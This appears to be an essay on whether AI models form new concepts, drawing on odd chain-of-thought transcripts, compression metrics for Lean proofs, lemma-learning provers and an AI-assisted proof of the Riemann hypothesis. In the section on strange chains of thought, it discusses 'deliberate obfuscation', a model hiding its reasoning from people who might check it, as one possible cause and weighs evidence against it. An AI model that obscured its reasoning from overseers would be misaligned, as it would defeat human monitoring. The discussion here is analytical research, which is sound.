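Mythos 5 reasons this way in the transcript. It lists the six of spades, jack of diamonds, nine of hearts and two of clubs as cards whose windows overlap, counts four, and marks the plan as dead. It then looks for a way to get the nine of hearts out of its cell sooner. The count rules out every plan in which these four windows overlap, while a failed arrangement of dominoes on the chessboard with missing corners rules out only that arrangement. The count also shows what would have to change for a plan to work.

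The enthusiastic readers are right that the transcript contains some abstraction, but the same concept is common elsewhere. A hotel needs as many rooms as the largest number of stays that overlap on any one night. Compilers, the programs that turn code into instructions for a processor, use the same idea to decide which values to keep in the processor's few fastest storage slots. The idea was probably in the model's training text, and applying it to a card game is the kind of reuse that the recombination view predicts.

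The transcript is hard to read mainly because the reader can't see the cards, and also because it has invented vocabulary and missing spaces. Anyone's quick notes on a game would be hard to follow without seeing the layout. The abstraction adds little difficulty, since a reader can learn what a window is in a minute. However, this is one excerpt, which Anthropic chose because it was so illegible, and other transcripts might contain less familiar concepts.

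### Other strange chains of thought

Anthropic also looked for illegible thinking outside the card puzzle, in about 2,900 automated test sessions per model, and found it was clearly more common in Mythos 5 than in three other Claude models. One published example has the Chinese word for "prove" in the middle of an English sentence. Claude Sonnet 5 also showed a modest increase in illegible thinking over earlier models. *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses* quotes Anthropic's description of that thinking, which mentions dense or repetitive text and occasional words in the wrong language. None of these features suggests that the models had formed a new concept.

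OpenAI's o3 produced stranger text. It used "watchers" for people who might read its reasoning, and sometimes repeated words such as "illusions" and "overshadow" many times in a row. 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, sets out six possible causes and what each would lead us to expect:

| Cause | What the odd text would be | What we should expect |
|---|---|---|
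| New, better language | A more efficient tool for reasoning | Removing it hurts performance a great deal |
| Spandrels | By-products that happened to accompany successful reasoning | Removing it hurts little or not at all |
| Context refresh | Filler that breaks up repetitive reasoning | It comes in large blocks, and removing it hurts somewhat |
| Deliberate obfuscation | An attempt to hide reasoning from people | It is more common when people are likely to check |
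| Natural drift | Random change in wording, as in an isolated human community | Penalising it costs nothing |
| Conflicting shards | Two learned procedures interfering with each other | It appears on unusual questions and doesn't grow much during training |

Several of these explanations could apply at once or in sequence. For example, odd words might start as by-products and later become useful. 1a3orn gives evidence against obfuscation. In o3's reasoning about ordinary science puzzles, "marinade" appeared 8,344 times as often as in normal human text. In alignment tests, where o3 would have had more reason to hide something, the word was less common, at 6,943 times the normal rate.

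Only the first cause, a more efficient language, could involve new abstractions, and even that language might consist entirely of abbreviations. The word "watchers" refers to a class of people, but English speakers already use it in much the same way.

Strange text became common in models trained with reinforcement learning. Arun Jose tested 14 reasoning models and found, according to NashTech's summary of the study, that this training pushed them towards illegible reasoning. In October 2025, shortly before the study came out, Jose commented on 1a3orn's post that Anthropic's models were the only exceptions Jose knew of. The Mythos 5 transcript shows that Anthropic's models are no longer an exception.

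Jose favoured a version of the by-product explanation in which the odd words are not part of the argument but still help a little. The model does a round of computation for every token it writes, so even a meaningless token might add computation that helps with the problem. Jose therefore expected that removing the words would make performance slightly worse. Such an experiment would be hard to interpret, because the edited text would be unlike the model's training data, and that alone could make performance worse.

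Meta's report on its coding model CWM, quoted in the same discussion, describes how training can reinforce useless text. Gibberish usually lowered the model's score, so it became less common early in training. Later it could increase again when attempts containing gibberish happened to succeed, because training reinforced everything in them.

### What happens when researchers change the text

Several experiments test whether unusual text in a model's reasoning is useful, and one approach is to discourage it. DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model for reasoning in a single language, and performance got slightly worse. 1a3orn takes such declines as a sign that random drift can't fully explain the unusual text.

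*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that preventing a model from switching to English when it answered questions in Chinese lowered its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 5.6 percentage points. But the same restriction improved its accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from China's university entrance exam, probably because the model was better at these problems in Chinese but still tended to switch to English. Mixing languages can therefore help or hurt accuracy, but the mixed reasoning is still written in words from human languages.

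Another approach is to penalise long responses. If pressure to be brief led models to form compact concepts, they should write less and still get the right answers. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a length penalty cut the average response of a small Llama model on school mathematics problems from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, but accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%, apparently because the model dropped steps it needed.

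*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) describes two phases in this kind of training. At first, shorter answers are more likely to be right, and the penalty removes redundant reasoning. As training continues, that link weakens and the model starts to reason too little. Better training can avoid much of the resulting loss of accuracy. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) cut response length by more than 70% and still got higher accuracy than earlier methods. But a model can also shorten its reasoning by leaving out repetition, so shorter reasoning with no loss of accuracy isn't enough to show that it has found a new concept.

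A third approach is to give a model reasoning that has nothing to do with the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example included a record of the steps taken by A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores whichever square seems to lie on the shortest route. They trained other models with the records swapped between mazes, so that each solution came with the steps for a different maze. These models did about as well as the ones trained on correct records, and better on unfamiliar types of maze.

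Even models trained on correct records often reached the right answer after invalid steps. Reinforcement learning made their answers more accurate but didn't make their steps more valid. So text can improve a model's results even when its apparent meaning has nothing to do with the problem. A drop in performance after strange text is removed therefore doesn't show that the text expressed a concept. But these were small models trained on a single task, and their records differed considerably from the FreeCell transcript, in which symbols follow particular cards and the model rejects plans based on the number of occupied cells.

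Readable reasoning isn't always the most useful for training. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports that training on R1's long, meandering reasoning, which people rated lowest for interpretability, produced more accurate student models than training on reasoning that people found easier to understand. Meandering text is hard to follow because it contains so much, whereas a compact new concept would shorten the text.

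Researchers have also tried to produce unreadable reasoning on purpose. In *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, they rewarded a small model for both correct answers and illegible text. The model never learned to do mathematics effectively in really illegible text, and even its longest illegible attempts did far worse than very short readable ones. A larger model might succeed, but the result suggests that rewarding illegible reasoning isn't enough to make it useful.

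NashTech tested a notation that contained a concept, "gap(A,B)", meaning the interval between any two steps. It asked AI agents to find timing bugs in the design of an online shop. Some worked in plain English, while others used the notation and had to inspect every gap. The agents using the notation needed almost four times as many tokens and found slightly fewer bugs on average (11.3 against 12.3). But they found one that the plain English agents missed, in which a crash between reserving an item and taking payment leaves the item locked forever. Three runs of each method are only slight evidence, but any benefit came from having to check every gap, since the notation didn't save space.

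None of these experiments tested Mythos 5 on its card puzzle. An informative experiment would rewrite the model's reasoning in plain English but keep the concept of windows, then keep the shorthand but remove the concept. If the model's success depends on the concept rather than the shorthand, only removing the concept should make it play much worse.

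## How to measure abstraction in a mathematical proof

Finding a concept in the FreeCell transcript took some interpretation, because the model never defined its words. In a Lean proof every definition and lemma is explicit, so a program can count how often each one occurs and how long the proof would be without it. Aksenov and colleagues, who work at Logical Intelligence, a company with its own automated theorem prover, think such counts show what is special about human mathematics. They think people discover and value only a tiny part of what follows from the axioms, the part that definitions can shorten.

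### Strings with and without order

Their model treats a deduction as a string of primitive symbols, and a definition or theorem as a name for a piece of the string. The strings form a monoid, which has closure, associativity and an identity, like a group, but doesn't need inverses. In this monoid, joining two strings never cancels any symbols.

The order of symbols matters in a free non-abelian monoid, as it does for letters in a word, but not in a free abelian monoid, where a string is just a count of each symbol.

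Writing the number 347 with only one symbol takes 347 copies of it. Adding names for ten copies and a hundred copies reduces this to 3 + 4 + 7 = 14 symbols. If every power of ten has a name, as in ordinary place notation, every nine extra symbols extend the range tenfold, so the gain is exponential even though there are only six names up to a million. If every square number has a name instead, four symbols are enough for any number, because every whole number is the sum of at most four squares. But this requires remembering a thousand names for the squares up to a million.

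The effect of order is easiest to see with strings of 1,000 symbols, each either a or b. If order doesn't matter, there are only 1,001 distinct strings, one for each possible number of a's. Four names, for ten a's, a hundred a's, ten b's and a hundred b's, are enough to write any of them in at most 28 symbols.

If order matters, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings. With a million names to shorten them, each position in a shortened string has about 2²⁰ possible symbols, so there are only about 2⁹⁸⁰ shortened strings of up to 49 symbols. Nearly every original string therefore needs at least 50 symbols, whichever names are chosen. That is at most a twentyfold saving, less than four names gave when order didn't matter.

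Aksenov and colleagues prove general versions of both results. When order doesn't matter, exponential gains require only that the number of names grow like the logarithm of the length. When order matters, the gains are only linear even if the number of names of each length grows as any fixed power of that length. Larger gains require the number of names to grow exponentially. The difference comes from how quickly the number of different strings grows with length. Some monoids in which order partly matters behave like the unordered kind.

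### Unwrapping Mathlib

Order matters in a formal proof, so one might expect mathematics to resemble the ordered model. Aksenov and colleagues tested this on the October 2025 version of Mathlib, in which they counted about 464,000 elements. Lean's built-in items have an unwrapped length of 1. The unwrapped length of any other item is the sum of the unwrapped lengths of the items it refers to, counting repeats. For example, a lemma that refers twice to an item of length 10 and three times to an item of length 4 has an unwrapped length of 32. An item's wrapped length is the number of tokens in its Lean source, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of references from it down to the built-in items.

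Median wrapped length stayed between roughly 50 and 120 tokens from the shallowest layers down to a depth of about 300. Median unwrapped length, however, roughly doubled with each layer. It also grew exponentially with wrapped length, by about a third for each extra token. In the most extreme case, a theorem about schemes (the basic objects of modern algebraic geometry) unwraps to about 10¹⁰⁴ primitive symbols. Nobody could write that string out, but a program can calculate its length by adding up the lengths of its parts.

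These three patterns fit the unordered model with a sparse set of names, while the ordered models fail to match at least two of them. Aksenov and colleagues infer that human mathematics is a small part of formal mathematics. The number of possible deductions grows exponentially with length, while the number that people care about grows only polynomially.

The measurements support this less strongly than they seem to. If every item is short and refers about twice to something in the layer below, unwrapped length will double with each layer whatever the subject. The counts also leave out the order of references, so they are not a direct test of whether order matters. It is also unclear which names produce most of the compression. When Aksenov and colleagues kept only definition-like elements as names, they got little compression, though they think some concepts compress proofs a great deal,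 such as filters, which unify many theorems about limits.

Mathlib also contains only mathematics that people chose to formalise, so the claim that the rest is less compressible needs a separate argument. Aksenov and colleagues consider theorems stating that a long logical formula is false whichever of its variables are true or false. Mathematicians believe that for typical formulas of this kind, the shortest proofs are exponentially long and amount to checking every case. If so, no definition would shorten them, whether a person or a machine introduced it. But definitions might still shorten proofs in other parts of mathematics that people have never explored, and one would look for an alien abstraction there.

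### Compression as a measure of interest

Aksenov and colleagues suggest that an AI system exploring mathematics could use compression to decide what deserves attention. They define two ratios for each element:

- Reductive compression is unwrapped length divided by wrapped length, for the statement and proof together. It is high where definitions save a lot of space.
- Deductive compression is the wrapped length of the proof divided by the wrapped length of the statement. It is high for results like Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes one line to state and a huge amount of work to prove.

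They acknowledge that deductive compression can reward dull theorems. One example is the statement that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. Some gigantic values of k have very short descriptions, but any proof of the statement within the system needs at least about √k symbols. Every such k gives another theorem with an enormous ratio, and few mathematicians would care about any particular one.

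To account for usefulness as well, they borrow from PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. They model a reader who usually moves from an element to something it refers to, but sometimes jumps to a random element, favoring those that score well on the two ratios. An element's interest is the share of time the reader spends there. An element can therefore have high interest because it compresses a lot or because other elements with high interest depend on it.

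Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested related measures against the main results that mathematicians often list in the documentation of Mathlib files. Each test paired a main result with another theorem from the same field. The ratio of proof length to statement length ranked the main result higher 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Depth did so 73% of the time, and a weighted combination of many features 78%. So depth and compression reflect what mathematicians value, but neither is enough alone. For instance, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines, and a routine calculation can have a short statement and a very long proof.

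The combination was much worse at choosing between close variants of a theorem. Gangloff had a language model write dull versions of known results, such as special cases and weaker statements. Without clues from the surrounding file, the measures picked the real theorem in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for random guessing. Even that small advantage seemed to come from patterns in how the model wrote the variants.

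How often later results used a theorem did not improve predictions of whether mathematicians would single it out. For definitions, later use was the best predictor and form was a weak one. A definition's form also failed to predict how much people would later use it. An important machine-made concept may therefore be hard to recognise when it first appears, because its value may show only after others have tried to use it.

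### Four measures for human and machine proofs

One could compare a human proof with a machine's proof of the same theorem by measuring how much longer each becomes when every definition and lemma is expanded, and how many layers of definitions and lemmas it builds on. One could also measure how often each new definition is reused and how much it shortens proofs other than the one it was introduced for.

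The ratio of unwrapped to wrapped length is the easiest measure to inflate. Mathlib contains a theorem that zero is an infinitesimal number. Its wrapped length is 8 and its unwrapped length is 3.6 × 10³¹, because the number system it belongs to takes many definitions to construct. An author could also define one item as two copies of something, the next as two copies of that, and so on. After 300 such definitions, the last would unwrap to about 10⁹⁰ symbols and contain no insight. Treating everything already in Mathlib as a primitive symbol removes the compression that comes from Mathlib, but not the compression that an author adds with needless definitions.

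Depth depends on how finely an author divides the work and on what counts as a layer. Aksenov and colleagues found about 300 layers in Mathlib, but Li and colleagues found only 84 because they built the network differently. *FormaTheoria* (2026), which describes a large Lean development based on the mathematical literature, reports a depth of 458 for one theorem about finite groups, not counting layers inside Mathlib. Yet half of the development's 30,298 definitions and theorems have a depth of two or less. Because the mathematics came from published work, a depth greater than Mathlib's doesn't mean the concepts are beyond people.

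One way to measure reuse is to count the later items that refer to a definition, but Li and colleagues found that the highest counts in Mathlib belong mostly to the basic machinery of the language. PageRank ranks mathematical foundations higher. Its top item is the basic construction of a category, a very general structure of objects and maps between them, which isn't among the 20 items with the most references. A third measure, betweenness, counts how often an item lies on the shortest path between two others, and it identifies links between fields. A new concept that unites two subjects might therefore have high betweenness long before it has many references.

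The most informative measure is how much a definition shortens proofs it was not made for. Aryal gives a rule for when a named lemma shortens a single proof. If proving the lemma takes p symbols and the proof uses it u times, writing it out each time takes u × p symbols. Proving it once and naming it takes p + u + 1. The name therefore saves space when

(u − 1) × p > u + 1

A lemma of 10 symbols used twice saves 7 symbols, because 20 become 13, while a lemma used only once never saves any. The same idea works for a new definition and a set of theorems chosen beforehand:

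saving = (total length of the proofs without the definition) − (total length with it) − (length of the definition)

Padding can't raise this figure, because a pointless definition doesn't shorten other people's proofs. Gangloff reports that Patel and colleagues used a similar measure in 2026, how much a theorem compresses the rest of a library, to check the ratio of proof length to statement length. The figure is hard to measure because it requires finding short proofs that don't use the definition, and one may exist even if a prover finds only long ones.

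Logicians have proved that one can eliminate every lemma from a proof in standard logic, but this can make the proof vastly longer. Aryal recounts an example by George Boolos in which the proof takes a few pages with a handful of lemmas. Without them, in a standard system, it would be too long to write down in the physical universe.

All four measures favor human concepts, because a library built by people contains only the compression that people have found. Mathlib already has names for human concepts, and if each name counts as a single symbol, their definitions add nothing to a proof's measured length. A proof based on a new machine concept has to include the definition, so it will look longer and less compressed. It is fairer to count the length of every definition that each proof uses, whether or not it is in Mathlib. Even then, human proofs have an advantage, because Mathlib's reviewers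 have spent years polishing its definitions and proofs.

### Lemmas in AI-written proofs

Aryal made the largest comparison so far, of about 26,000 AI-written proofs with about 143,000 proofs from Mathlib and 3,195 from human research projects. The AI-written proofs had at least ten steps each and came from 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's public library of AI-written mathematics. A program removed every intermediate claim from each proof, looked for repeated pieces, and calculated how much shorter the proof would be if each piece worth naming appeared only once. It then measured how much of this reduction the proof's original intermediate claims could achieve.

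| | Mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs that are longer with their intermediate claims than without | 13% | 26% | 40% |
| Share of the available saving achieved | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| The same share in proofs without automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |

Automation matters because some tactics write long, repetitive arguments into a proof, and an author can't name the pieces inside them.

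OpenAI's proofs were longer than Mathlib's mostly because they used more automation. Their intermediate claims also wasted some space, almost all of it in claims used exactly once. Such claims save no space but can make an argument easier to follow, and most of Mathlib's intermediate claims are also used only once. OpenAI's proofs also had more repetition to remove. Their useful claims saved slightly more space in absolute terms than Mathlib's did, so the low share doesn't mean that the AI's lemmas compress less.

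The savings are also small. Naming every repeated piece worth naming would shorten an average proof by about 3% in Mathlib and 8% in OpenAI's library. Aryal found larger savings from lemmas shared across a whole project. Writing them all out made the median project about 2.1 times as long in Mathlib and 2.8 times as long in OpenAI's library, but the difference between the libraries could easily be due to chance.

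Aryal's method detects only identical pieces, so it also misses the kind of compression that matters most here. A proof might use the fact that 5 × 6 is even and, later, that 8 × 9 is even. A mathematician would prove once that n(n + 1) is always even, but the program would find nothing to share because the two calculations aren't identical. It would miss the concept of a group for the same reason. Measuring general lemmas on this scale is still an open problem.

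Style also affects the comparison. Aryal measured how far the mix of proof steps in OpenAI's library differed from Mathlib's and got 280 bits. The figure rose to 316 when the program counted two arithmetic tactics separately, though they do the same job. Mathlib had recently switched from one to the other, while OpenAI's library still used the old one. The libraries also prove different theorems, so comparing human and machine proofs of the same theorem would be cleaner.

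### Systems that learn their own lemmas

Computers have been proposing mathematical concepts for half a century. Gangloff describes AM, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in 1976. It used hand-written rules to judge which concepts were interesting, and it rediscovered the prime numbers. Recent systems use language models to build libraries of lemmas, and researchers have checked whether any of the lemmas can be reused.

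*LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes a system that saves lemmas as it solves problems and modifies them into new ones. The system solved more problems on miniF2F, a standard set of formal mathematics problems, and the paper credits the growing library of lemmas. But *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined the published logs and found that the system had learned over 20,000 lemmas and used only about 6% of them in its final proof attempts. Exactly one lemma appeared in two solutions. The system did about as well when the researchers stopped it from sharing lemmas between problems.

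The lemmas might still have helped as examples to copy with small changes. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) looked for this too and found that the system could use a relevant lemma, but the evidence was against reuse across problems, whether word for word or with edits. So a growing library and a better score don't show that a system has learned general concepts. One also has to compare the system with a version that has sharing switched off and gets the same amount of computation.

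*DreamProver* (2026) describes a system designed to produce more general lemmas. It alternates between proving theorems and reorganising its lemmas by generalising some, merging similar ones and discarding others. It keeps the resulting library for later problems, whereas Seed-Prover collects lemmas separately for each problem. Reorganising and keeping lemmas in this way is closer to what mathematicians do with their own results. The paper reports better results on new theorems, but LEGO-Prover's scores also improved, so DreamProver's library needs the same checks as LEGO-Prover's.

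*MathlibLemma* (2026) instead asks a model to fill gaps in a human library. The model reads a Mathlib file and proposes at least 100 obvious lemmas that are missing from it. Other parts of the system then judge, formalise and try to prove them. The system could save people a lot of work, but it is designed to find facts that are obvious from existing concepts. A high count of new lemmas would therefore be weak evidence that the model forms new concepts.

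New definitions are a harder problem. In *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, Min, He and colleagues (2026) point out that progress on difficult theorems often requires abstractions that reorganise and compress what people already know. They report that in their example, Euclidean geometry, the best method for translating theorem statements into formal language succeeded 71.4% of the time, but only with definitions and lemmas that people had already formalised. They knew of no method that tried to build those. Systems can now do much more of this work. Gangloff notes that Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in eleven days, largely on its own. But the proof was already known, and people had already invented its main concepts.

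Tsoukalas and colleagues came closer to automating invention in 2025. Gangloff describes a system in which an agent builds a theory from basic definitions while a language model writes programs that rate how interesting each concept is. The system keeps the rating programs that lead the agent to discover more concepts. This rewards concepts for producing other concepts, which could favour a large family of definitions that nobody needs. It would be a stricter test to reward concepts for shortening proofs of theorems chosen beforehand.

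## What the AI proofs of 2026 show

Old unsolved problems are a good place to look for concepts that people lack, because mathematicians have already tried the concepts they have. In 2026, AI systems solved several such problems. The best documented case is the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, proved with Claude in November.

### What the Riemann hypothesis states

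Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number n, roughly one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln n for every n from 2 to a million gives an estimate of about 78,630 primes, and the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis implies a limit on how large the error in this estimate can get as the range grows.

It does this through the zeta function. For s greater than 1, this is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points, called the nontrivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero has real part 1/2. According to *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026), an online database lists more than 103 billion of them, all with real part 1/2, but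 a finite list cannot rule out an exception beyond it.

Each nontrivial zero adds a wave to the error in the count of primes up to x. If the zero has real part σ, the height of its wave grows roughly like x^σ. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs, so a zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6. When x is a trillion, x^0.6 is about 16 times as large as √x. If the hypothesis is true, there are no such zeros, and no wave grows faster than about √x.

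### Alpöge's part and Claude's

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge had the two of them try to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and worked out which part of the real problem resembled the simplified one. From then on, Alpöge says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The project took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November.

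The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's method for proving a similar statement about equations in finite number systems, such as the remainders on division by 7. The method uses multiplicity, the number of times over that a polynomial is zero at a point. For example, (x − 3)² is zero twice over at 3. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting each as many times as its multiplicity. If one can build such a polynomial that is zero ten times over at every solution of an equation, the equation has at most ten solutions, and a higher multiplicity at the same degree would lower that limit.

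A polynomial is zero twice over at a point if its derivative is also zero there. The ordinary whole numbers have nothing like a derivative, so Stepanov's method doesn't carry over directly. Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. An automorphic form is a highly symmetric function, and a theta lift turns an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into an automorphic form for another. Number theorists have used theta lifts since the 1970s. In the proof, each lift replaces one more unit of multiplicity, and the chain has about √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X.

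Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that Alpöge credits this whole idea to Claude. But in the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says that ideas from the simplified problem "led us" to chain theta lifts, and credits Claude with the length √X. So the evidence that Claude chose the length is better than the evidence that it came up with the chain without help. The choice of length startled Alpöge, who added, "And yet, what else could it be?"

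A later written version of the proof, Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, shows why the length matters. The argument estimates the volume of a shape built from automorphic forms in two ways. The upper estimate falls by a fixed amount R with each lift, where R measures how far a weighted sum over primes exceeds its expected value. The lower estimate comes from arithmetic and doesn't fall in this way. With m lifts, comparing the two gives, in simplified form,

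m × R ≤ E

Here E combines all the errors. With suitable scaling, E grows more slowly than any positive power of x, so R is at most about E/m. When m is about √x, the excess is at most slightly more than 1/√x, which is the bound the Riemann hypothesis requires. Liu uses the smallest power of two that is at least √x, so when x is a million, the chain has 1,024 lifts.

### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as Lean code without a paper. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, counts 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines. Maier reports that the code contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, nearly three times as many as Mathlib had in July, and no comments. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks the proof probably contains more Lean code than people have ever written.

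Alpöge drafted an English version with Claude but chose not to publish it. It was more than 250,000 pages long, and reading it at twenty pages a day would take 34 years. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker program took under 28 minutes to check the entire Lean proof. Two days after the release, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end.

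A proof this long introduces a great many names, but many of them may not stand for anything worth learning. One critic of the code objected that it defines some quantities to fit the inequalities in which they appear. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) replies that this is a valid way to prove something, and gives a small example. To prove that 2xy ≤ x² + y², one can define H as (x² + y²)/2. Since (x − y)² is never negative, xy is at most H, and the result follows.

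The reply is right about validity, but H in this example is only a label. It doesn't shorten the proof, and nobody would use it elsewhere. The number of definitions in the Riemann proof is therefore weak evidence of how many new concepts it contains.

### A proof over two hundred times shorter

Alpöge expected others to simplify the argument greatly and quickly. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten Lean proof of the same five theorems. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes two editions and reports that the compact one passed all of Lean's checks.

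| Version | Lines | The first proof is longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude | 17,374,215 | 1 |
| Sernau and colleagues, readable edition | about 300,000 | about 58 |
| Sernau and colleagues, compact edition | about 76,000 | about 229 |

More than 98% of the first proof's lines were therefore unnecessary, even compared with the readable edition. Most of its length didn't come from the theorem's difficulty, and certainly didn't come from concepts too deep to state briefly. The compact edition may also be much longer than the shortest possible proof, since five days is a short time to look for one.

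The compact edition has 794 files, about 221 times fewer than the first proof. Files average a little under 100 lines in both, so the compact edition must be shorter mainly because it has far fewer files. Sernau and colleagues may have removed repeated arguments, found more general lemmas or taken a shorter route. We can't tell from the totals how much each of these contributed, and only more general lemmas would be conceptual compression.

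Line counts are also a poor measure of description length. The two editions of the shorter proof differ in line count by a factor of four even though they prove the same theorems, and much of that difference could be layout. A Lean author can spread a calculation over ten lines or put it on one. If lines in the compact edition were four times as long as lines in the first proof, the true ratio would be about 57. One line can also call a tactic that generates thousands of steps. Comparing wrapped lengths in symbols, with every definition counted, would avoid the layout problem.

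The rewriting is also relevant to Aenugu's argument that people invent compact concepts because they find long arguments tedious. Lean's kernel accepts a proof of 17 million lines just as it accepts one of 76,000, so Claude had little reason to be brief the first time. When people wanted a shorter proof, Claude helped write one within days. This suggests that models may leave a proof long, even if they can shorten it, because nothing rewards them for doing so. It is unclear how much of the compression was Claude's own work, since Sernau and colleagues worked on it too.

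### Explaining the proof to people

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into three stages:

1. Arithmetic gives an upper bound on a weighted sum over primes. This is the stage that uses the chain of theta lifts.
2. Analysis shows that a zero with real part greater than 1/2 would violate the bound.
3. Reflection rules out zeros with real part less than 1/2, because each would have a partner on the other side.

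According to the guide, the first stage is the hard one and the other two are well understood. Most early explanations succeeded at the later stages but left part of the first unproved.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide the day after the announcement and extended it to 265 pages a day later. He wrote it with Claude and two other AI systems, in the style of classical number theory. The guide proves two estimates from published theorems, and deduces the Riemann hypothesis from these estimates and one main inequality. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. It also works through the simplest case of the construction in full.

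*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), posted on 2 December, gives a much shorter derivation. It needs an average of a sum over primes only at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on), because sampling at these points still detects any zero that would break the hypothesis. Holtz says the paper doesn't derive the arithmetic bound. It makes the analysis easier to follow but doesn't address the step that involves the theta lifts.

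The number theorist Jack Thorne lectured on the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. A lecture can explain the strategy of such a proof but can't include every estimate.

Liu's account is more complete. It runs to about 700 pages and also covers the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same statement about a larger family of functions. It follows Sernau's arrangement and relies only on published mathematics and its own proofs, not the Lean code. Liu used AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic for drafting, reasoning and checking, and the account appeared within ten days of Alpöge's announcement.

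Establishing the arithmetic bound is much harder than deriving the hypothesis from it. In Liu's paper, the bound takes up five parts and 600 pages, and the derivation takes up one part and 7 pages. A derivation that assumes the bound can therefore be short, but it leaves out nearly all of the proof.

Liu's version is about 360 times shorter than Alpöge's 250,000-page draft. A small part of the difference arises because a mathematician writing in English can cite a published theorem in one line, while the Lean proof had to prove every theorem that Mathlib lacked. Someone can also write out a proof with an AI system's help without being able to explain it unaided. Still, specialists can now read the argument and discuss the idea of a chain of lifts that plays the role of multiplicity.

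### A map of five proofs

Before the proof, many people thought the problem would require a deep new insight. In March, the neuroscientist Tony Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the mathematician Terence Tao said it would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. In October, Tao said that current AI couldn't make headway on it, and predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Alpöge announced the proof five weeks later. Zador says that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. That leaves Tao's other possibility, a new connection between areas.

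Zador used Claude to map how widely five Lean proofs range over mathematics. AI systems helped find two of them, the Riemann proof and OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. People found the other three, which prove Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's theorem on Fourier series and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture.

Zador first grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields, then assigned each file of a proof to a field from the names in it. From these assignments he calculated two numbers for each proof:

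- The effective number of fields. A proof spread evenly over ten fields scores 10, while a proof that touches ten but does nearly everything in one scores little more than 1.
- The share of links that cross between fields, where a link is one step of a proof using another.

The Riemann proof scored highest on both measures, with 12 fields and 29% of its links crossing between fields. Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching far more moves than a person could. Every theorem already follows from the axioms, so he treats a proof as a path through a huge tree of possible arguments. On this reading, Claude found the proof by searching across every field at once.

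Length could explain the number of fields, since a longer proof will touch more of them. The effective number partly corrects for this, because repeating every step ten times would leave it unchanged. But a Lean proof has to build whatever it needs that Mathlib lacks, and a long proof may have to do this in many fields, including some that are only background. Sernau's rewriting offers a good check because it proves the same theorems in far fewer lines. If it also covers about 12 fields, length isn't the explanation.

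The two numbers also aren't independent, because we'd expect a proof that covers more fields to have a larger share of its links cross between them. If a proof's steps were spread evenly over 12 fields and its links joined steps at random, 92% of the links would cross between fields. With only 3 fields, 67% would. The Riemann proof's 29% is far below both figures, and most of its steps rely on others in the same field.

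Assigning files to fields is also unreliable. The interactive map of the Lean code classifies files with a different program, whose choices agree with a language model's reading only about half the time. Zador warns that he isn't a mathematician, that the analysis was automated, and that he assigned files more roughly for Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes. The five proofs are also of five different theorems, so it is hard to tell whether the Riemann proof is broad because AI wrote it or because any proof of that theorem would be.

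The map is reasonable evidence that the Riemann proof is broad, but much weaker evidence of how Claude found it. Every human proof is also a path through the same tree, including the proofs that led mathematicians to define groups. No computer could try every path, since ten choices at each of a hundred steps would give 10¹⁰⁰ of them. Any system that finds a long proof must have some way to ignore almost all of these paths, and a good concept is one way to do that.

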